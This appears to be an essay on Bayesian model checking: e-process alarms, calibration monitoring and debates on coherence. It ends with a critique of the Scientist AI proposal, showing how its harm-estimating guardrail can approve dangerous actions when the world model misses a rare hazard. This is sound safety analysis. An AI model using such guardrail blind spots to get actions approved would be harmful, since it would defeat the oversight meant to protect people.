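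R_t = e_t × (R_{t−1} + 1)

If the model is right, R_t grows by 1 per step on average, because 1 unit of new money goes in at each step. If the analyst raises an alarm when R_t reaches 1,000, the expected amount put in by then is at least 1,000, so the average time until a false alarm is at least 1,000 steps. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo call this kind of process an e-detector.

In the coin example, this detector takes at most about 350 tosses to detect the bias, whether the bias begins after a thousand tosses or a million. But it will eventually raise false alarms, and there could be about ten in 10,000 tosses if the analyst restarts it after each one. This is acceptable if an alarm only prompts someone to look at a graph. A lifetime bound on false alarms makes more sense if an alarm shuts down a service or starts an expensive investigation.

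### Monitoring calibration

Farran's PITMonitor uses the lifetime bound to monitor predictive models already in use. It computes the probability integral transform of each outcome, as the leave-one-out tests do, and ranks it among all earlier transforms. Every rank is equally likely if the transforms are independent and keep the same distribution. If the distribution changes, some ranks become more common, and the method learns to bet on them.

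PITMonitor tests whether a model's calibration has changed, not whether the calibration is good. A model that has always been overconfident doesn't trigger an alarm, but one whose calibration suddenly improves may trigger one. The analyst has to examine the probability integral transforms after an alarm to see whether calibration got better or worse.

Farran tested PITMonitor on 10,000 simulated streams of predictions from a neural network, with a change after 2,500 observations. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of streams and detected the change in all the others. These are the average delays, compared with those of ADWIN, an established method that looks for changes in an average:

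| Change | PITMonitor | ADWIN |
|---|---|---|
| Abrupt, for all inputs | 77 | 27 |
| Gradual, for all inputs | 189 | 27 |
| Abrupt, for some inputs and then more | 1,919 | 115 |

ADWIN was faster in every case and had fewer false alarms (0.9%). But its guarantee applies to a single window of data, so the risk of a false alarm accumulates in a longer stream. The experiment doesn't show how large that risk becomes, because the model was right for only 2,500 observations. Four other standard detectors raised false alarms in more than 90% of streams, although Farran used their default settings, and tuning them might have reduced this.

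PITMonitor has particular trouble detecting late changes. The longer the calibration has been stable, the more data the method needs to change its bets. Meanwhile, observations made after the change are added to the ones it uses for comparison, so the ranks gradually look normal again. If the evidence grows too slowly, the method may never raise an alarm.

An alarm comes some time after the change, so Farran also estimates when the change happened. For each possible starting point, the method calculates how much better an uneven distribution of ranks explains the later data than an even one, and picks the point with the strongest evidence. The average error was 1.2 observations for the abrupt change, 6.8 for the gradual one, and about 1,840 for the one that spread in stages. The last error is so large because the method tends to pick the strongest stage instead of the first.

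### After a revision

As long as the model stays the same, the analyst can keep multiplying the old wealth by new factors, even if a suspicious result was the reason for collecting more data. Ordinary Bayesian updating doesn't change the model, because the likelihood and the prior determine in advance how the predictions will respond to every possible observation.

An analyst who changes the likelihood or the prior has to restart the wealth at 1, because the accumulated wealth is evidence against the old model. The new e-process can use only observations that had no influence on the revision, normally those that arrive afterwards or that the analyst had set aside. Testing the revised model on the data that prompted the revision would use them twice, as an ordinary posterior predictive check does. For the physical models, the guarantee likewise assumes that the fit doesn't depend on the residuals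 under test. In the ice-stream experiment, Kazlauskaite fitted and tested the model on the same data, so the 1% false-alarm rate there is a simulation result and has not been proved.

A revised model needs its own test. Kazlauskaite tried to repair the wrong models by adding the shapes that had won the most money. In the diffusion problem, adding the top five reduced the error of one prediction from 15.3% to 3.4%. With a different fault, adding the top three raised the error of the same prediction from 12.0% to 16.9%.

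For PITMonitor, the analyst must also discard the earlier transforms. Otherwise PITMonitor would compare the new model's transforms with the old model's, and a successful recalibration could cause an alarm. The analyst can still use what they learned from the old data about likely faults, because this affects only the choice of rivals, and any rival is valid if it predicts each observation before that observation arrives.

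Each restart also brings a new chance of a false alarm. If ten successive models are all correct and each is allowed a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm could be about 40%. To keep the total below 5%, the analyst can divide the 5% among the models as Farran divides the initial money, allowing the kth model a false-alarm rate of 5%/(k(k + 1)). The threshold is then 40 for the first model, 120 for the second and 2,200 for the tenth. With the tenth model, detecting the 60% coin would take about 380 tosses instead of 150.

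## Is model checking coherent within Bayesian inference?

Restarting the wealth after each revision keeps false alarms under control, but it leaves open whether a Bayesian may revise a model at all. Bayes' rule only moves probability around within the set of models the analyst started with. If that set, M, has probability 1 beforehand, then any data y that M allows give

p(M | y) = p(y | M) × 1 / ( p(y | M) × 1 + p(y | not M) × 0 ) = 1

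If analysts assign a model M probability 1, conditioning on the data can't lower that probability, however poorly M predicts the data. Yet analysts do abandon M after a failed check. Either they never believed M with probability 1, or they changed their minds in a way that Bayes' rule does not describe.

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) gives a small example. A food inspector orders five dishes at a restaurant and tests each for salmonella with a strip that she assumes to be perfect. She considers two hypotheses. In a careful kitchen each dish has a 1% chance of being infected, and in a careless one 20%. All five strips come out positive. This has a probability of one in ten billion if the kitchen is careful and 0.00032 if it is careless. If she began with equal probabilities, she is now more than 99.9999% sure that the kitchen is careless. Then it occurs to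 her that the strips may be contaminated and would turn positive on anything. If they are, her calculation contained no error, but the true explanation was not among the hypotheses she considered.

### Data that did not occur

A second objection is that p-values violate the likelihood principle, under which two results that give proportional likelihoods for the parameter should lead to the same conclusions about it. Bayesian updating obeys this principle because a constant factor in the likelihood cancels in Bayes' rule. A p-value is a tail area, so it also depends on the probability of results more extreme than the observed one, which did not occur.

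Suppose the inspector's first two dishes test positive and the third negative. If she had planned to order three dishes, the likelihood of two positives is 3p²(1 − p), where p is the infection rate. If she had planned to order until the first negative, it is p²(1 − p). Her posterior is the same either way. But the plan affects the posterior predictive p-value, as it did in the conflict test for the coin. The p-value for the number of positives is about 10% under the first plan and 4% under the second.

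In *The error-statistical philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Mayo (2013) concludes that everyone who uses Bayesian p-values apparently violates the likelihood principle. She doesn't criticize them for this, because she disputes the principle and values p-values for showing what the data would be like if an assumption were false.

One can also reply that the principle assumes the likelihood is right, whereas a check tests that assumption. This reply works as long as the analyst has no rival model in mind. Once the analyst has one, the principle also applies to the larger set of models, and only the probabilities they gave to the actual data should matter. A likelihood ratio, such as the e-processes of the previous section, uses only those probabilities, but it requires a rival model. The objection has little force for the inspector's five positives out of a planned five,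 because no result could have been more extreme.

### Widening the prior

Subjective Bayesians, who treat probabilities as a person's degrees of belief, answer the first difficulty by saying that the inspector should never have given her two hypotheses a combined probability of 1. Dennis Lindley called this Cromwell's rule: only logical truths should have probability 1 and only logical falsehoods probability 0. Gelman and Shalizi quote similar advice from a textbook by Schervish, who sees no role for tests without an alternative. He says that anyone willing to consider models outside the set should enlarge it and recompute the posterior.

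If the inspector had initially assigned a probability of one in a thousand to the strips being contaminated, five positives would have raised it to 86%, and she would not have needed a check. But she would have had to think of contamination beforehand.

She could instead have widened her prior without thinking of any particular fault, for example by allowing every infection rate between 0 and 100%. After five positives, she would have given the next one a probability of 6/7. That is a much better prediction than 20%, but she would attribute the positives to a filthy kitchen. Bruno de Finetti, who founded much of the subjectivist theory, might not have objected, because he held that only observable events strictly have probabilities and that a parameter is a convenient device for predicting them. But the inspector has to decide whether to close the restaurant, so she needs to know what a laboratory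 would find in the food.

Even the wider prior assumes that the results are exchangeable, so the inspector could never learn from the data that their order matters, just as the analyst of the coin never learned about the runs. Gelman and Shalizi doubt that a prior could ever be widened enough to cover every possibility. Very flexible models still rely on assumptions, such as independence given the parameters, and a prior over everything compatible with our knowledge would be impossible to compute with or interpret. They add that Savage, another founder of the theory, may never have meant it to apply outside "small worlds", simplified problems in which one can list all the possibilities.

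### A coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated

A theorem that Philip Dawid published in 1982, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, makes the difficulty sharper. Consider a forecaster who gives a probability p_i to each of a series of events and learns each outcome x_i (1 if the event happens, 0 if not) before making the next forecast. If her forecasts all come from one joint probability distribution, updated by Bayes' rule, then under that distribution

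(1/n) Σ (x_i − p_i) → 0 with probability 1

This is because each difference between forecast and outcome has an expected value of zero given the earlier outcomes, so the average difference approaches zero in the long run. The same holds for any infinite set of occasions chosen using only earlier outcomes. For example, the analyst forecasting the coin with runs is certain that, among tosses that follow a head, the share of heads will approach the average forecast. The forecasts approach 50%, but the actual share is 90%.

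The inspector's forecasts for the five dishes were 10.5%, 19.1% and then about 20%. If she goes on ordering, she will keep forecasting about 20%, and every strip will turn positive. She had given an endless run of positive strips a probability of zero. Someone else would recalibrate and forecast close to 100%, but she cannot do this by conditioning. Dawid considered the consequences destructive for the theory of coherence.

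A wider prior may make the forecaster calibrated on more kinds of sequences, but she will still be certain that she is calibrated on the one she faces, because the theorem holds for every coherent forecaster. The theorem is less troubling for a finite number of dishes. The inspector's own model gave five positives a probability of only 0.00016, so she can say without contradicting herself that something very surprising has happened, although the model doesn't specify how she should respond.

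### Box's division of labour

Box assigned that decision to criticism, which he kept separate from estimation. Both start from the same joint distribution of data and parameters, so a coherent person can accept the results of both. Going from a small probability to a new model isn't a Bayesian calculation, and Box didn't present it as one. In the example, criticism produces only the figure of 0.00016, and the inspector has to come up with the idea about the strips.

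Evans sees something illogical in this for a subjective Bayesian. The prior describes the inspector's beliefs about the kitchen, and nobody thinks a random draw from those beliefs determined how the kitchen would be run. He would therefore first ask whether the data are surprising under every distribution the likelihood allows. The conclusion here is the same, because the probability of five positives is only 0.00032 even if the kitchen is careless.

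Evans acknowledges that some Bayesians reject all such checks because they think the checks lead to incoherence. He answers that the likelihood and the prior are both subjective choices, and that the data, if properly collected, are the only objective thing to compare them with. But he wants analysts to choose their checks before seeing the data, so that they don't search for defects.

### Models as conjectures

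Gelman and Shalizi deny that anyone holds the belief that makes model checking seem incoherent, which is that one of the models under consideration is certainly true. Most statisticians think their models are all false, so their degree of belief in the whole set is 0, not 1. Only the fictional Bayesian agent that computes the posterior is certain, and the statistician can stop using that agent. On this view, a model is a conjecture in the philosopher Karl Popper's sense. The analyst assumes it, deduces what data it would produce, and revises it if the real data look different. The prior is another assumption, used to stabilise the estimates, and needn't express anyone's beliefs.

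They illustrate this with their work on American voters. Their first model let states differ in how Republican they were but assumed that income had the same effect everywhere. Graphs showed that it didn't fit, so they let the effect of income vary too. Rich and poor voters turned out to differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability of either model. They also point out that physicists around 1900 knew that Newtonian physics had serious problems before anyone had a replacement.

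Gelman and Shalizi also distrust the probabilities of models because these can depend heavily on a choice of prior that barely affects the parameter estimates. Gelman (2013), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics (with all the discussions!)*, gives the example of a well-estimated parameter whose prior standard deviation changes from 100 to 1,000. The estimate hardly moves, but the prior density near it falls about tenfold, and so do the odds of this model against any other. He was answering a reader who had suggested that a failed check is really an informal Bayesian judgement that some better model must be easy to find. Gelman granted that this view might be fruitful, but said that it isn't what he does.

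Under this view, the inspector does the natural thing. She treats the two hypotheses as a working assumption, notices that neither would produce five positives, and looks for what is wrong. But if she never believed that assumption, it is less clear what her 99.9999% meant.

### Replies to Gelman and Shalizi

*The humble Bayesian* (Morey, Romeijn and Rouder, 2013) is one of five comments published with Gelman and Shalizi's 2013 paper. Morey and colleagues agree that analysts should check models and consider whether the inferences can apply to the real world, but they want to keep Bayesian confirmation as the central method. In *Rejoinder to discussion of ‘Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics’*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) summarise their worry: if the prior is only a stabilising device, the posterior loses its interpretation, and so do the simulated data used in the check. An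 analyst who doesn't commit to the prior also has less to refute.

Mayo objects to calling the procedure deductive. A prediction always depends on auxiliary assumptions, so a failed prediction shows only that something is wrong, not what, a difficulty named after the physicist Pierre Duhem. When all five dishes test positive, the fault could lie in the list of kitchens, the strips, or the assumption that dishes are infected independently. A contaminated sauce on all five dishes would explain the positives just as well as contaminated strips. An inspector who blames the strips because of the failed check alone commits what Mayo, following Aris Spanos, calls "error fixing". Dipping an unused strip in sterile water would separate the two explanations. Mayo also asks how other causes of the misfit in the voter study were ruled out before a varying effect of income was chosen as the explanation.

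Mayo also warns that passing a check counts in a model's favour only if the check would probably have detected a fault had there been one. Suppose a kitchen is careful but one test strip in five gives a false positive. The results would look almost the same as those from a careless kitchen with working strips, so a model that assumes a careless kitchen and working strips would fit well, and that fit would be no evidence that the strips work. Gelman and Shalizi accept this principle, but Mayo finds that they don't explain how to calculate the chance of detection. In their rejoinder, they concede that they have no settled rule for when a discrepancy is large enough to act on, or for what to do next.

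Kruschke argues the opposite, that checking can be fully Bayesian. When analysts see a pattern in a graph, their brains may be weighing possible patterns by something like Bayes' rule. He says they should then add the suspected pattern to the model and estimate it instead of computing a p-value. He simulated 50 points along a curve with some extreme outliers and fitted a straight line with normal errors. A discrepancy for curvature, built from the two end points and the two middle ones, had a p-value of 0.116. When he added a curvature term and allowed for outliers, the 95% interval for curvature ran from 0.201 to 0.258, far from zero. This second model had the same form as the one that generated the data, yet an odd discrepancy he invented after looking at its residuals had a p-value of 0.032.

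These results don't make the check unnecessary. The first discrepancy used only four of the 50 points, and the outliers had inflated the estimated noise, so it had little power. In the second case, Kruschke chose the discrepancy because the data looked odd in that respect. Choosing a new term in the same way carries a similar risk, though he notes that a sceptical prior and the greater uncertainty of a larger model reduce it. Above all, the analyst has to notice the curvature before adding a term for it. Similarly, the inspector could estimate the probability that her strips were contaminated, but only after the five positives had led her to consider it.

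In their rejoinder, Gelman and Shalizi call the idea of automating this step interesting. They can imagine an artificial intelligence that fits models and expands them from a stock of parts, but they cannot imagine how it would judge a discrepancy without a "homunculus" inside it to look at the graphs.

In their comment, Borsboom and Haig asked for an account of how scientists build and confirm models, not just how they reject them. Gelman and Shalizi agree that their own account is incomplete. Senn pointed out that an analyst who keeps revising a model until it fits is using a procedure whose error rates differ from those of the final model. Gelman and Shalizi don't know how much this matters, and suggest studying simple cases with a fixed rule for when to stop revising.

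### What does "none of the above" predict?

A Bayesian could try to avoid the problem by reserving some probability for a catch-all hypothesis, which says that none of the listed hypotheses is true. Suppose the inspector reserves 1% and splits the rest equally between the two kitchens. To update, she needs the probability of five positives under the catch-all, and the answer depends almost entirely on it:

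| Assumption about the catch-all | Probability of five positives | Posterior probability of the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Five positives are very rare | 0.000001 | 0.006% |
| It predicts as the listed hypotheses do on average | 0.00016 | 1% |
| All 32 sequences of results are equally likely | 0.031 | 66% |
| All numbers of positives from 0 to 5 are equally likely | 0.17 | 91% |
| Five positives are certain | 1 | 98% |

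None of these assumptions follows from "none of the above", because that catch-all includes contaminated strips, strips that never turn positive, and every possibility nobody has thought of.

Wenmackers and Romeijn therefore leave both the prior and the predictions of the catch-all unspecified, developing a suggestion that Abner Shimony made in 1970. They call this open-minded Bayesianism. The "vocal" version keeps the unknown quantities in the formulas as symbols, while the "silent" version makes every probability conditional on one of the listed hypotheses being true. Both versions still give the relative probabilities of the listed hypotheses, so the careless kitchen is 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. But the inspector no longer has an unconditional probability that the kitchen is careless, which she would need to weigh the consequences of closing it.

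When someone proposes a new hypothesis, Wenmackers and Romeijn take it out of the catch-all, give it a prior retroactively and apply the old data to it. The probability ratios among the old hypotheses stay the same. If the inspector gives all three hypotheses equal priors, the posterior probability that the strips are contaminated is 99.97%. If she gives contamination a prior of one in a thousand, the posterior is 86%, and with a prior of one in 100,000 it is 6%. She has to choose this prior after seeing the five positives, when it is hard to judge how plausible contamination would have seemed before.

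This framework doesn't replace checking, because Wenmackers and Romeijn leave the decision to look for a new hypothesis outside their model. They say the typical reason to look for one is that every listed hypothesis gave the data a very low probability, which is the same surprise that Box and Evans test for.

Letting old data support new hypotheses also creates a problem, because someone can always invent a hypothesis that predicts the past perfectly and, after it fails, invent another. *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021) proves that the proposal loses the classical guarantee that its forecasts eventually merge with those of the true hypothesis. The paper offers a forward-looking version that keeps a form of the guarantee. One way to remove the advantage of hindsight is to treat the new hypothesis as if it had predicted the old data only as well as the inspector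 did. The hypothesis of contaminated strips would then keep its prior of one in a thousand, and each further positive would multiply its odds against the careless kitchen by five. It would take five more positives to make contaminated strips the more probable explanation. This resembles restarting an e-process after a revision. It seems too strict for the inspector, who had good reason to suspect the strips, but it protects against explanations invented to fit the old data.

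### Can revising a model lead to a sure loss?

The usual argument for coherence is about betting. De Finetti showed that if someone's betting prices violate the rules of probability, a bookmaker can combine bets so that the person loses whatever happens. The philosopher David Lewis extended the argument to changes of belief.

Suppose the inspector trades at the prices implied by her two hypotheses, but the bookmaker knows that after five positives she will raise the probability of a sixth from 20% to 90%. He proceeds as follows:

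1. Before the tests, he buys a ticket from her for $200. It pays $1,000 if the sixth dish is positive, and she refunds the price if the first five are not all positive.
2. He also sells her, for 11 cents, a ticket that pays $700 if the first five are all positive. At her probability of 0.00016, this price is fair.
3. If the first five are all positive, he sells the first ticket back to her at her new price of $900.

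If the first five are not all positive, she gets nothing for her 11 cents. If they are, she loses $700 on the first ticket and wins $700 on the second, so she loses 11 cents either way.

The argument requires the bookmaker to know in advance how the analyst will revise. If she might just as well have lowered the probability to 5%, he would not know whether to buy or sell the first ticket. An analyst who revises because of an idea nobody had foreseen is therefore not exposed to a sure loss. The argument also requires her to be willing to buy or sell at the model's prices before the data arrive.

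The subjectivists are right, however, about planned revisions. If the inspector already knows that five positives would convince her that a sixth is 90% likely, she should price the first ticket at $900 from the start, which means including the third hypothesis in her prior. The same problem affects analysts who fix a sequence of replacement priors in advance to avoid tuning the prior to the data. Their rule is public, so a bookmaker could exploit the planned switch if the analysts bet according to the original prior. Betting according to a mixture of the priors would avoid this.

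Refusing to revise can cost far more than 11 cents. If the strips are contaminated and the inspector sticks to her two hypotheses, she will sell $1 tickets on each further positive for 20 cents and lose 80 cents every time, for as long as she keeps ordering. She is still coherent, because coherence only rules out bets that lose in every case she considers possible, and she doesn't consider contamination possible. Gelman and Shalizi make a related point about the axioms behind Bayesian updating. Many learning procedures have axioms, so to prefer these, one would need to know that they lead towards the truth, which they don't guarantee when the prior excludes it.

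Someone who shares their view can also decline to bet at the model's prices, since those are the agent's probabilities and not the analyst's. Declining removes the threat of a sure loss. But the inspector still has to decide what to do about the restaurant, and if she doesn't act on the model's probabilities, she needs other probabilities to base the decision on.

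## How far can a learned world model diagnose its own misspecification?

The food inspector needed an idea from outside her model before she could suspect the strips. People who rely on a world model, a learned system that assigns probabilities to statements about the world, would like the system to come up with such ideas itself. The Scientist AI is a proposed world model. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and gives a mathematical argument for its safety. The paper reports no experiments, so we can judge only the design.

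### A predictor and its target

The design starts by rewriting the training data. This step records direct measurements and proven theorems as facts, and nearly everything else as something that someone said at a certain time and place. A web page claiming that the Earth is flat becomes the true statement that its author made the claim, which leaves open what shape the Earth is. Bengio and colleagues specify what this rewriting must achieve but don't provide a finished algorithm.

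The theories that explain these records are causal models, programs that compute each variable from its causes and some random noise. A prior P₀ gives every theory some probability and favours those with short descriptions. Conditioning on the data set D_n gives the target posterior:

P_n( · ) = P₀( · | D_n)

Nobody could compute P_n exactly, so a neural network Q, the predictor, is trained to return a number Q(y | x) close to P_n(y | x) for a statement y in a context x. Another network, the Explainer, can propose relevant unobserved facts, and Q then averages over whether they are true. The training error is zero only if Q equals P_n on every question.

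The target posterior, P_n, also differs from the true distribution, P*. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if it aims to report P_n regardless of the effects of its answers. They acknowledge that P_n can be wrong because of misspecification, too little data or a bad prior.

### What the safety bound measures

Before the system releases an answer, a guardrail uses Q to estimate how much the release would raise the log-odds of some specified harm, compared with giving no answer. If the increase reaches a threshold α, the system withholds the answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, taken together, would still raise the log-odds of harm by more than a fixed limit despite the guardrail. The main theorem says that at every step of training

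Pr{ Q is dangerous } ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with about the same training error, and C limits how much training can increase that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are small because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes and training never rewards a predictor for the consequences of its answers.

They give the example of a chatbot that could harm 100 users only if the guardrail wrongly approved 100 of its replies to each of them. If each mistake had an independent 1% chance, the probability of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They stress that the theorem doesn't assume independence, and that the real probability could be far higher because a single misunderstanding about mental health could cause all 10,000 mistakes.

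The definition of "dangerous" measures harm by P_n, not by P*. Suppose that releasing certain answers causes accidents, but P_n doesn't represent the connection. Then no predictor counts as dangerous because of these accidents, and the bound holds however many occur. The safety argument also assumes that the guardrail would keep the total risk low if Q matched P_n exactly, but this risk is measured by P_n too. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems don't settle whether P_n represents the relevant hazards. *AI and World Models* (2026) argues more generally that any proof of safety depends on what the world is like, so it can be no better than the world model behind it.

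### Two gaps

The error in an answer has two parts:

Q(y | x) − P*(y | x) = [ Q(y | x) − P_n(y | x) ] + [ P_n(y | x) − P*(y | x) ]

We call the first bracket the approximation gap and the second the modelling gap. The coin that comes up in runs has a 90% chance of landing heads after a head, but a system whose theories all assume independent tosses has a target of 50%. If the network returns 53%, the approximation gap is 3 percentage points and the modelling gap is −40. More computation could remove only the approximation gap.

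The proposal tries to rule out this situation by assuming that at least one of its theories is correct. Bengio and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that a theory can be a program of any length, so a theory with runs would be included. If its description were 20 bits longer than that of independent tosses, it would start out about a million times less probable. But the data favour it by about 0.53 bits per toss, so the two theories would be equally probable after about 38 tosses. A very broad prior therefore works well for the coin, provided that the network finds the theory with runs.

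Inconsistencies among the system's answers reveal an approximation gap, because P_n obeys the rules of probability exactly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), the earlier paper on the proposal, argues that the predictor can learn from unlimited data simulated by the world model, much as a program given one page of rules can learn Go by playing against itself. This should narrow the approximation gap with computation alone. But the simulations come from the system's own theories and reproduce any error in them, so detecting the modelling gap takes new observations.

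### Consistency among answers

Suppose Q gives rain a probability of 30%, a wet street 90% if it rains, and a wet street 20% if it doesn't. The probability of a wet street must then be

0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

If Q returns 50%, at least one of the four answers differs from the target posterior, and we can detect this without observing the street. Bengio and colleagues propose related tests of whether Q interprets its questions correctly. For example, Q should assign the same probability to paraphrases and translations of a claim, and it should distinguish whether a claim is true from whether someone made it.

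One can also query Q about the target itself, since "P_n(y | x) is above 1%" is a mathematical statement that is either true or false. If Q assigns an accident a probability of 0.1% but assigns a 30% probability to the target being above 1%, the two probabilities are inconsistent, because the second implies that the target's expected value is at least 0.3%.

Passing these tests doesn't show that Q is close to P_n, because training may have missed a good theory. Bengio, in *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, calls this a missing mode and considers it the most serious kind of approximation error. Suppose two theories each have half of the target posterior. Under one, an action is harmless, and under the other, it has a 20% chance of causing harm, so the target probability of harm is 10%. If training missed the second theory, the network's estimate is 0%, and all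 its estimates can still be consistent with each other.

Sampling theories from the network doesn't reveal the omission, because the network almost never produces a theory to which it assigns low probability. Bengio suggests searching more widely and including every theory that people have written down, so that the system would miss only theories that humans had also missed. But *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* compares the search to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter, and says there is no guarantee of finding them all.

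Once someone names a missing theory, the system can compute the theory's prior and likelihood and correct the mistake. But the same network may have to supply the likelihood, and it tends to underestimate it for theories that require a lot of computation. The system could therefore favor a theory that needs little computation over a more accurate theory of a hazard that needs more. According to the 2025 paper, researchers have so far tried these inference methods only on short theories about particular domains and have not yet shown that they scale.

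### A hazard that is a hundred times too common

Comparing the answers with new outcomes tests both gaps at once, because the outcomes come from P*. If the answers are consistent and further computation doesn't change them, the target posterior is the most likely source of any mismatch. The e-processes described earlier would quickly detect a large error for common events, but errors for rare hazards are much harder to detect.

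Suppose Q and P_n agree that a certain kind of action causes an accident once in 1,000,000 times, but the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The number of independent observations n that gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident satisfies

1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ = 0.95

which gives n = log 0.05 / log 0.9999, or about 30,000. On average, three accidents will have happened by then. If there has been only one, the evidence is still modest, because the model gives a 3% probability to at least one accident in 30,000 observations. A 95% chance of seeing two accidents takes about 47,000 observations. The model gives that result a probability of only about 0.1%.

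An e-process with the correct rival model does somewhat better. Each accident multiplies its wealth by about 100, and every 100 observations without an accident reduce it by about 1%. With an alarm threshold of 20, the first accident triggers the alarm if it occurs within about 16,000 observations, which has an 80% chance.

Observing no accidents in 10,000 observations does little to test a model's estimate that the risk is 1 in 1,000,000. The 95% upper limit on the risk is still about 3 in 10,000, which is 300 times the model's estimate. Lowering that limit to 1 in 1,000,000 would take about 3 million observations without an accident.

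The posterior updates just as slowly. Each observation favours the correct rate over the wrong one by about 0.0005 bits on average, a thousandth of what each toss provides in the example of the coin with runs. If the correct theory is 20 bits longer than the wrong one, its posterior probability catches up after about 38,000 observations, compared with 38 for the coin.

In the meantime, the guardrail can let the action through. Suppose the risk of an accident without the action is 1 in 10 million, and the action raises the log-odds by 2.3 in the model but by 6.9 in reality. With a threshold of α = 3, the guardrail would approve an action it should block.

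These figures assume independent observations at a constant rate. If the accident depends on a design flaw that is either in every copy of a machine or in none, 30,000 observations of that machine could provide little more evidence than one.

### What recorded data cannot show

Some errors would remain hidden even in an unlimited record. Suppose a factory notes once an hour whether a valve is open and whether the pressure is high. The valve is open half the time. The pressure is high in 90% of the entries where the valve is open and low in 90% of those where it is closed. The valve might control the pressure, or the pressure might move the valve. Any possible record is equally probable under both theories, so more entries can't help distinguish them. But if an operator opens the valve by hand, the pressure should be high 90% of the time under the first theory and only 50% under the second.

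Bengio acknowledges that even infinite observational data can fit several causal models. If the two theories have equal priors, the target posterior is 70%, which at least reflects the doubt. If one of them is 10 bits shorter, it is about a thousand times more probable, and the target posterior nearly matches its prediction, which hides the doubt. Holding out part of the record to test that prediction wouldn't help, because the record contains no case where the operator opened the valve by hand.

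People's intentions and beliefs raise a similar problem, since Bengio and colleagues count them as unobservable. With enough computation, Q could become almost certain that the target probability of some hidden intention lies between 20% and 30%, but it would be certain only about the result of a calculation, which could still be wrong about the person.

A hazard can also be observable but absent from the data. Suppose a chemical plant has never operated above 80 degrees, and a reaction would get out of control at 120. Theories with and without this reaction may predict the past equally well. The proposal assumes that each future event follows a mechanism that also governed some past event. This seems reasonable for laws of nature, but the records may still contain too little information to identify the mechanism.

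Other faults leave traces in the data, but the system may never test for them. Suppose it chooses discrepancies for which its plausible theories make different predictions. If all those theories treat coin tosses as independent, it has no reason to count how often a toss repeats the previous result. Asking the system whether it is well calibrated doesn't help either, because by Dawid's theorem every coherent forecaster expects to be well calibrated. A second system with similar training may miss the same faults.

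### Is a neutral prior enough?

To address the worry that the prior itself might steer the system towards harm, Bengio and colleagues want a neutral prior that covers a broad range of theories and favours theories only for being shorter. Each theory then gains or loses weight by how well it explains the data, not by what would happen if people used the predictor. If a theory involving a malicious agent came to dominate, they expect people could discover it by asking Q for its explanations. Such a theory would also predict the harm the agent causes, which would make the guardrail more cautious.

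This is a good reply to the suspicion that the target posterior has goals of its own. But a prior can be indifferent to outcomes and still give a real hazard too little probability. A theory's brevity also depends on the language it is written in. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* calls the choice of language an important question and leaves open whether the Bayesian formalism is agnostic enough about the choice of theories. If a different language made the correct theory of the accidents 10 bits longer relative to its rival, it would take about 19,000 more observations to offset the added length.

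Bengio and colleagues say their accuracy guarantees hold only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, as is common in learning theory. With finite data and computation, they recommend safety margins and abstention when uncertainty is large. For example, if Q is very likely to be within δ of P_n, then Q must be more than δ below a risk limit before one can trust that P_n is also below it. This margin covers the gap between Q and P_n. In the accident example, Q equals P_n, so δ is zero, but the answer is still wrong by a factor of 100.

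They also argue that limited data don't give the predictor a reason to steer the world. That seems right, but an accident can happen without any steering. The paper explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes due to a lack of data or computation.

### Critics, experiments and abstention

Outside critics can name a missing theory or a discrepancy the system wouldn't have tested. They are most useful when they know something that isn't in the training data. Since the design already includes published theories, an engineer who remembers an unreported near miss may contribute more than someone who has read those theories.

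Bengio and colleagues also suggest that red teams, which deliberately look for failures, search for dangerous predictors among those with similar training error. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it. The search would be more informative if the red teams judged harm themselves, because P_n may not detect it.

Experiments can provide information that existing records don't contain. If the operator opens the valve by hand 20 times, one theory predicts high pressure about 18 times and the other about 10. One objection is that a system that only predicts can never learn what causes what. The 2026 paper's reply is that people, or openly specified software around the predictor, can gather this information, while the predictor itself has no goals.

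If a system always chooses the experiment with the highest expected information gain under its posterior, it will test the theories it has neglected last. Testing a theory with a probability of one in a million has an expected gain of at most about 0.00002 bits, while deciding between two equally probable theories can gain a whole bit. It therefore makes sense to reserve part of the budget for experiments with a low expected gain, since one of them could vindicate a neglected theory.

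For rare hazards, experimenters can also make conditions harsher. If this raises the accident rate to 1 in 100, about 300 trials give a 95% chance of seeing at least one accident. But estimating the risk under normal conditions then requires a model of how conditions affect it, and that model could be wrong too.

Under the safety argument, developers may respond to the results by adding new observations to the data and retraining, but they may not choose among trained versions by how well each predicted events after its release. Choosing that way could favour a predictor that made the world easier to predict.

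Abstention is the simplest remedy, but the guardrail triggers it using Q's own estimate of harm. In the accident example, the guardrail never withholds anything, because Q gives a wrong estimate with high confidence. A stricter rule would ignore that confidence and use only the bound the record supports, which is a risk of up to 3 in 10,000 after 10,000 observations without harm.

Another option is to allow for the chance that the model is wrong about the hazard. If someone estimates that chance at 1 in 1,000, and the risk in that case at 1 in 100, the overall risk is about 1 in 90,000, or eleven times the model's figure. As with a catch-all hypothesis, both estimates have to come from outside the model.

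Both rules would also block many harmless answers. Bengio and colleagues point out that their analysis assumes withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but a doctor who gets no answer about a drug interaction still has to decide what to prescribe.
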